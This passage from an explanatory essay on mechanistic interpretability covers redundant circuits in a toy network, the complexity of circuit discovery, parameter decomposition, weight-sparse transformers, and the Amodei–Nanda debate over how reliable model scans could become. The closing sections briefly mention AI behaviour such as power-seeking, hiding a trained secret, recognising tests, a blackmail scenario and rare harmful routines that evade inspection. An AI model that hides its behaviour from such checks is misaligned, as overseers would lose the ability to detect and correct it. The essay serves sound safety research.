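- h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is more than 0.5. The last two columns show the total when only two of the units are working.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Total | h₁ and h₂ only | h₃ and h₄ only |
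|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of units gives the right answer every time, but stops working if it loses a unit. The pairs use different methods. h₁ and h₂ compare the inputs with each other, while h₃ and h₄ count the ones and cancel the total if there are two. A researcher who found one pair could easily mistake it for the only explanation. If she then deleted that pair to remove the ability, the other pair would still give the right answer.

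Even a single circuit can fit more than one description. We could say that h₃ and h₄ detect "exactly one" or "an odd number". These mean the same thing for two inputs, but would lead us to expect different answers from a version with three.

More demanding tests can narrow the choice. When both inputs are 0.5, the whole network outputs yes, and h₃ and h₄ alone also output yes, but h₁ and h₂ alone output no. Another test restores the deleted units one at a time. Adding h₃ to the circuit of h₁ and h₂ makes it wrongly output yes for inputs 1 and 1. The circuit of h₃ and h₄ works whatever happens to the other two units. Both tests favour h₃ and h₄, but in a large network nobody can try every input or every combination of components.

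In trained networks too, researchers can draw different conclusions about circuits depending on how they extract and compare them, as the title of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) indicates. The paper compares circuits from small networks that learned the same family of tasks, some with ordinary weights and some with mostly zero weights.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

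The network above has only 16 possible subsets of units, so anyone can check them all, but a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigated whether a clever method could avoid checking every subset.

Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output for *one* input is NP-complete. Anybody can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method is guaranteed to find one in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a circuit that works for *every* input is in an even harder class, because just checking a proposal might mean trying every input. If each input consists of 100 yes-or-no values, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

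Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in networks with few layers. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help, because no fast method is guaranteed to find one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that transformers contain as components.

However, these worst-case results show only that no fast method works on every possible network, and trained networks might be easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far points against it. They also note that researchers could translate the one-input problem into SAT, a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve well in practice despite the same worst-case difficulty.

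Researchers can also settle for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is easier to find. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be essential, but may also contain units it doesn't need. To find one, researchers can delete units one by one until the answer changes. In the example, with inputs 1 and 0, they could delete h₁ and then h₂ without changing the answer, but deleting h₃ next would change it from yes to no. So h₃ and h₄ form a quasi-minimal circuit for that input. h₃ is essential to it, but h₄ isn't, because it is zero. For a network with 1,000 units, this method takes at most 1,000 deletions.

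Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method that removes components one at a time. The method suits the easier problem, so it can find useful circuits, but those circuits may contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set. Faster methods have the same limitation. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows only as a power of the network's size. Unless the standard conjecture is wrong, such a method can't guarantee the smallest circuit.

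For most purposes, an explanation with 12 components is nearly as useful as one with 10. The difference matters more if a researcher wants to prove that a behaviour has no other cause, because she then has to rule out every other circuit.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations that a computation produces, and their features depend on the size of the dictionary. *Parameter decomposition* tries to describe the computation itself by splitting the weights into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings, but still applied it only to small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete, though small,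 language model.

Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. A layer's table of weights, W, is approximately a sum of such pieces:

W ≈ Σ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ,

where **v**ᵢ is the direction that piece i reads and **u**ᵢ is the direction that it writes. In the heater network, a single piece accounts for all four weights. It subtracts the room temperature from the target, then adds the result to the first unit and subtracts it from the second. A larger layer needs many pieces, and there can be more of them than the layer has dimensions, so the method can in principle separate computations that overlap in superposition.

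A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours solutions in which few pieces are important, and it requires the model's predictions to stay almost the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is wholly or partly removed. This is the kind of test that h₁ and h₂ failed, because restoring h₃ without h₄ led to a wrong answer. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random ones and others that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.

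Bushnaq and colleagues studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into pieces. The model uses about 10,000 of these pieces, and an average of 205 matter for each token. Many have roles that people can describe. For example, two of them combine to detect the word "it" with certain verbs such as "is". Some computations are spread over several attention heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would miss them. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions.

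This method leaves the original model unchanged, but the pieces reproduce it imperfectly. The table gives the pieces' prediction error, followed by how far through training the original model was when it had the same error.

| What is running | Error | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
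| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important pieces running, the model predicts no better than it did about a tenth of the way through training. This is still respectable, since Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

The search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces gave a more worrying result. The model's predictions had a KL divergence from the original ones of 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160 steps, so removing the wrong combination can wreck the model. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim to have settled how much robustness an explanation needs.

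Scale is another problem. If a trillion-parameter model had the same ratio of pieces to weights, it would have about 350 million pieces. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 700 years to look at them all. Nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same, but programs would probably have to do most of the labelling.

### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle a finished one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, set most of a network's weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each table after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each unit has few connections to trace.

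They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a small circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same prediction error. Deleting a circuit and leaving everything else in place badly damaged performance on its task.

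The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a Python list, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It detects every opening bracket and averages over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that in a very long list, the average would become too small and the model would close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation let them predict an error on cases they hadn't seen, which is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible story about the circuit. The shared mistake also suggests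 that ordinary models use a similar method, although a different method could have the same weakness.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models overall.

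Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, a concept may still be spread over several units that also do other things. Larger models would have much bigger circuits, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may have no simple description.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

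To learn about an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then edited the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the edit to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These early results come from two hand-picked units in a four-layer model, but they show that a readable sparse model can sometimes help to control an ordinary one.

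### How much to expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but that people can still influence the order in which things are built. He wants developers to build something like an MRI scanner for models. In a passage quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025), he imagines them scanning a model for problems such as power-seeking, correcting it and scanning it again, as a doctor might follow a treatment.

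Part of Amodei's evidence is an exercise at Anthropic in which teams looked for flaws in models. ZME Science, a news site, reports that some teams succeeded, especially with interpretability tools, and that Anthropic wants interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, Amodei also argues that every advance makes models easier to diagnose. On that view, the research is worth doing even if nobody ever explains a whole network.

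Neel Nanda used to share the larger ambition, but has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

The size of a large network is one reason for pessimism about understanding it fully. If a model had 350 million pieces and researchers could explain 99% of them, 3.5 million would remain unexplained, and a harmful routine that operates only in rare circumstances could be among them. Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism therefore requires an account of nearly everything in it, even though finding one may take just one good explanation.

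Nanda still considers interpretability useful. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says he has become "a big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring but effective, and he recommends a portfolio of methods. If each of three independent checks missed a tenth of all problems, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But checks that share a blind spot would together miss far more, and methods that all rely on the same model's activations could easily share one.

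In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work that it can test on today's systems. The team measures progress on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems chosen to stand in for a safety goal. One such task might be to uncover a secret that researchers have trained a model to keep. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the team's posts on the change, recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or fitting a probe, and designing something more complicated only if these fail.

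Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, where adding a simple vector to the activations worked better than complex methods. This is a good reason to try simple methods first, but a successful edit can be hard to interpret, as in the blackmail scenario described earlier.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their language suggests. Detecting *most* problems doesn't require a complete account of the weights, just as an MRI scan doesn't explain every cell in the body. The two differ mainly over how reliable such a scan of a model could become. The exercise at Anthropic supports Amodei's claim that the tools can help people find flaws. It is much weaker evidence that a model with a clean scan is safe, especially if nobody thought to look for its most serious flaw.

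*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field still has to solve. Its authors come from both camps and include Nanda, several researchers from Anthropic, and Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to develop parameter decomposition. That method has since advanced from toy examples to a language model with 67 million parameters. This is real progress, but a trillion-parameter model would be about 15,000 times larger.

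As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model and its bridges on a narrow range of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain everything a frontier model does. This would need less computing power and produce a targeted explanation. They haven't yet tried it on a frontier model, and it could still miss deception outside the chosen tasks.
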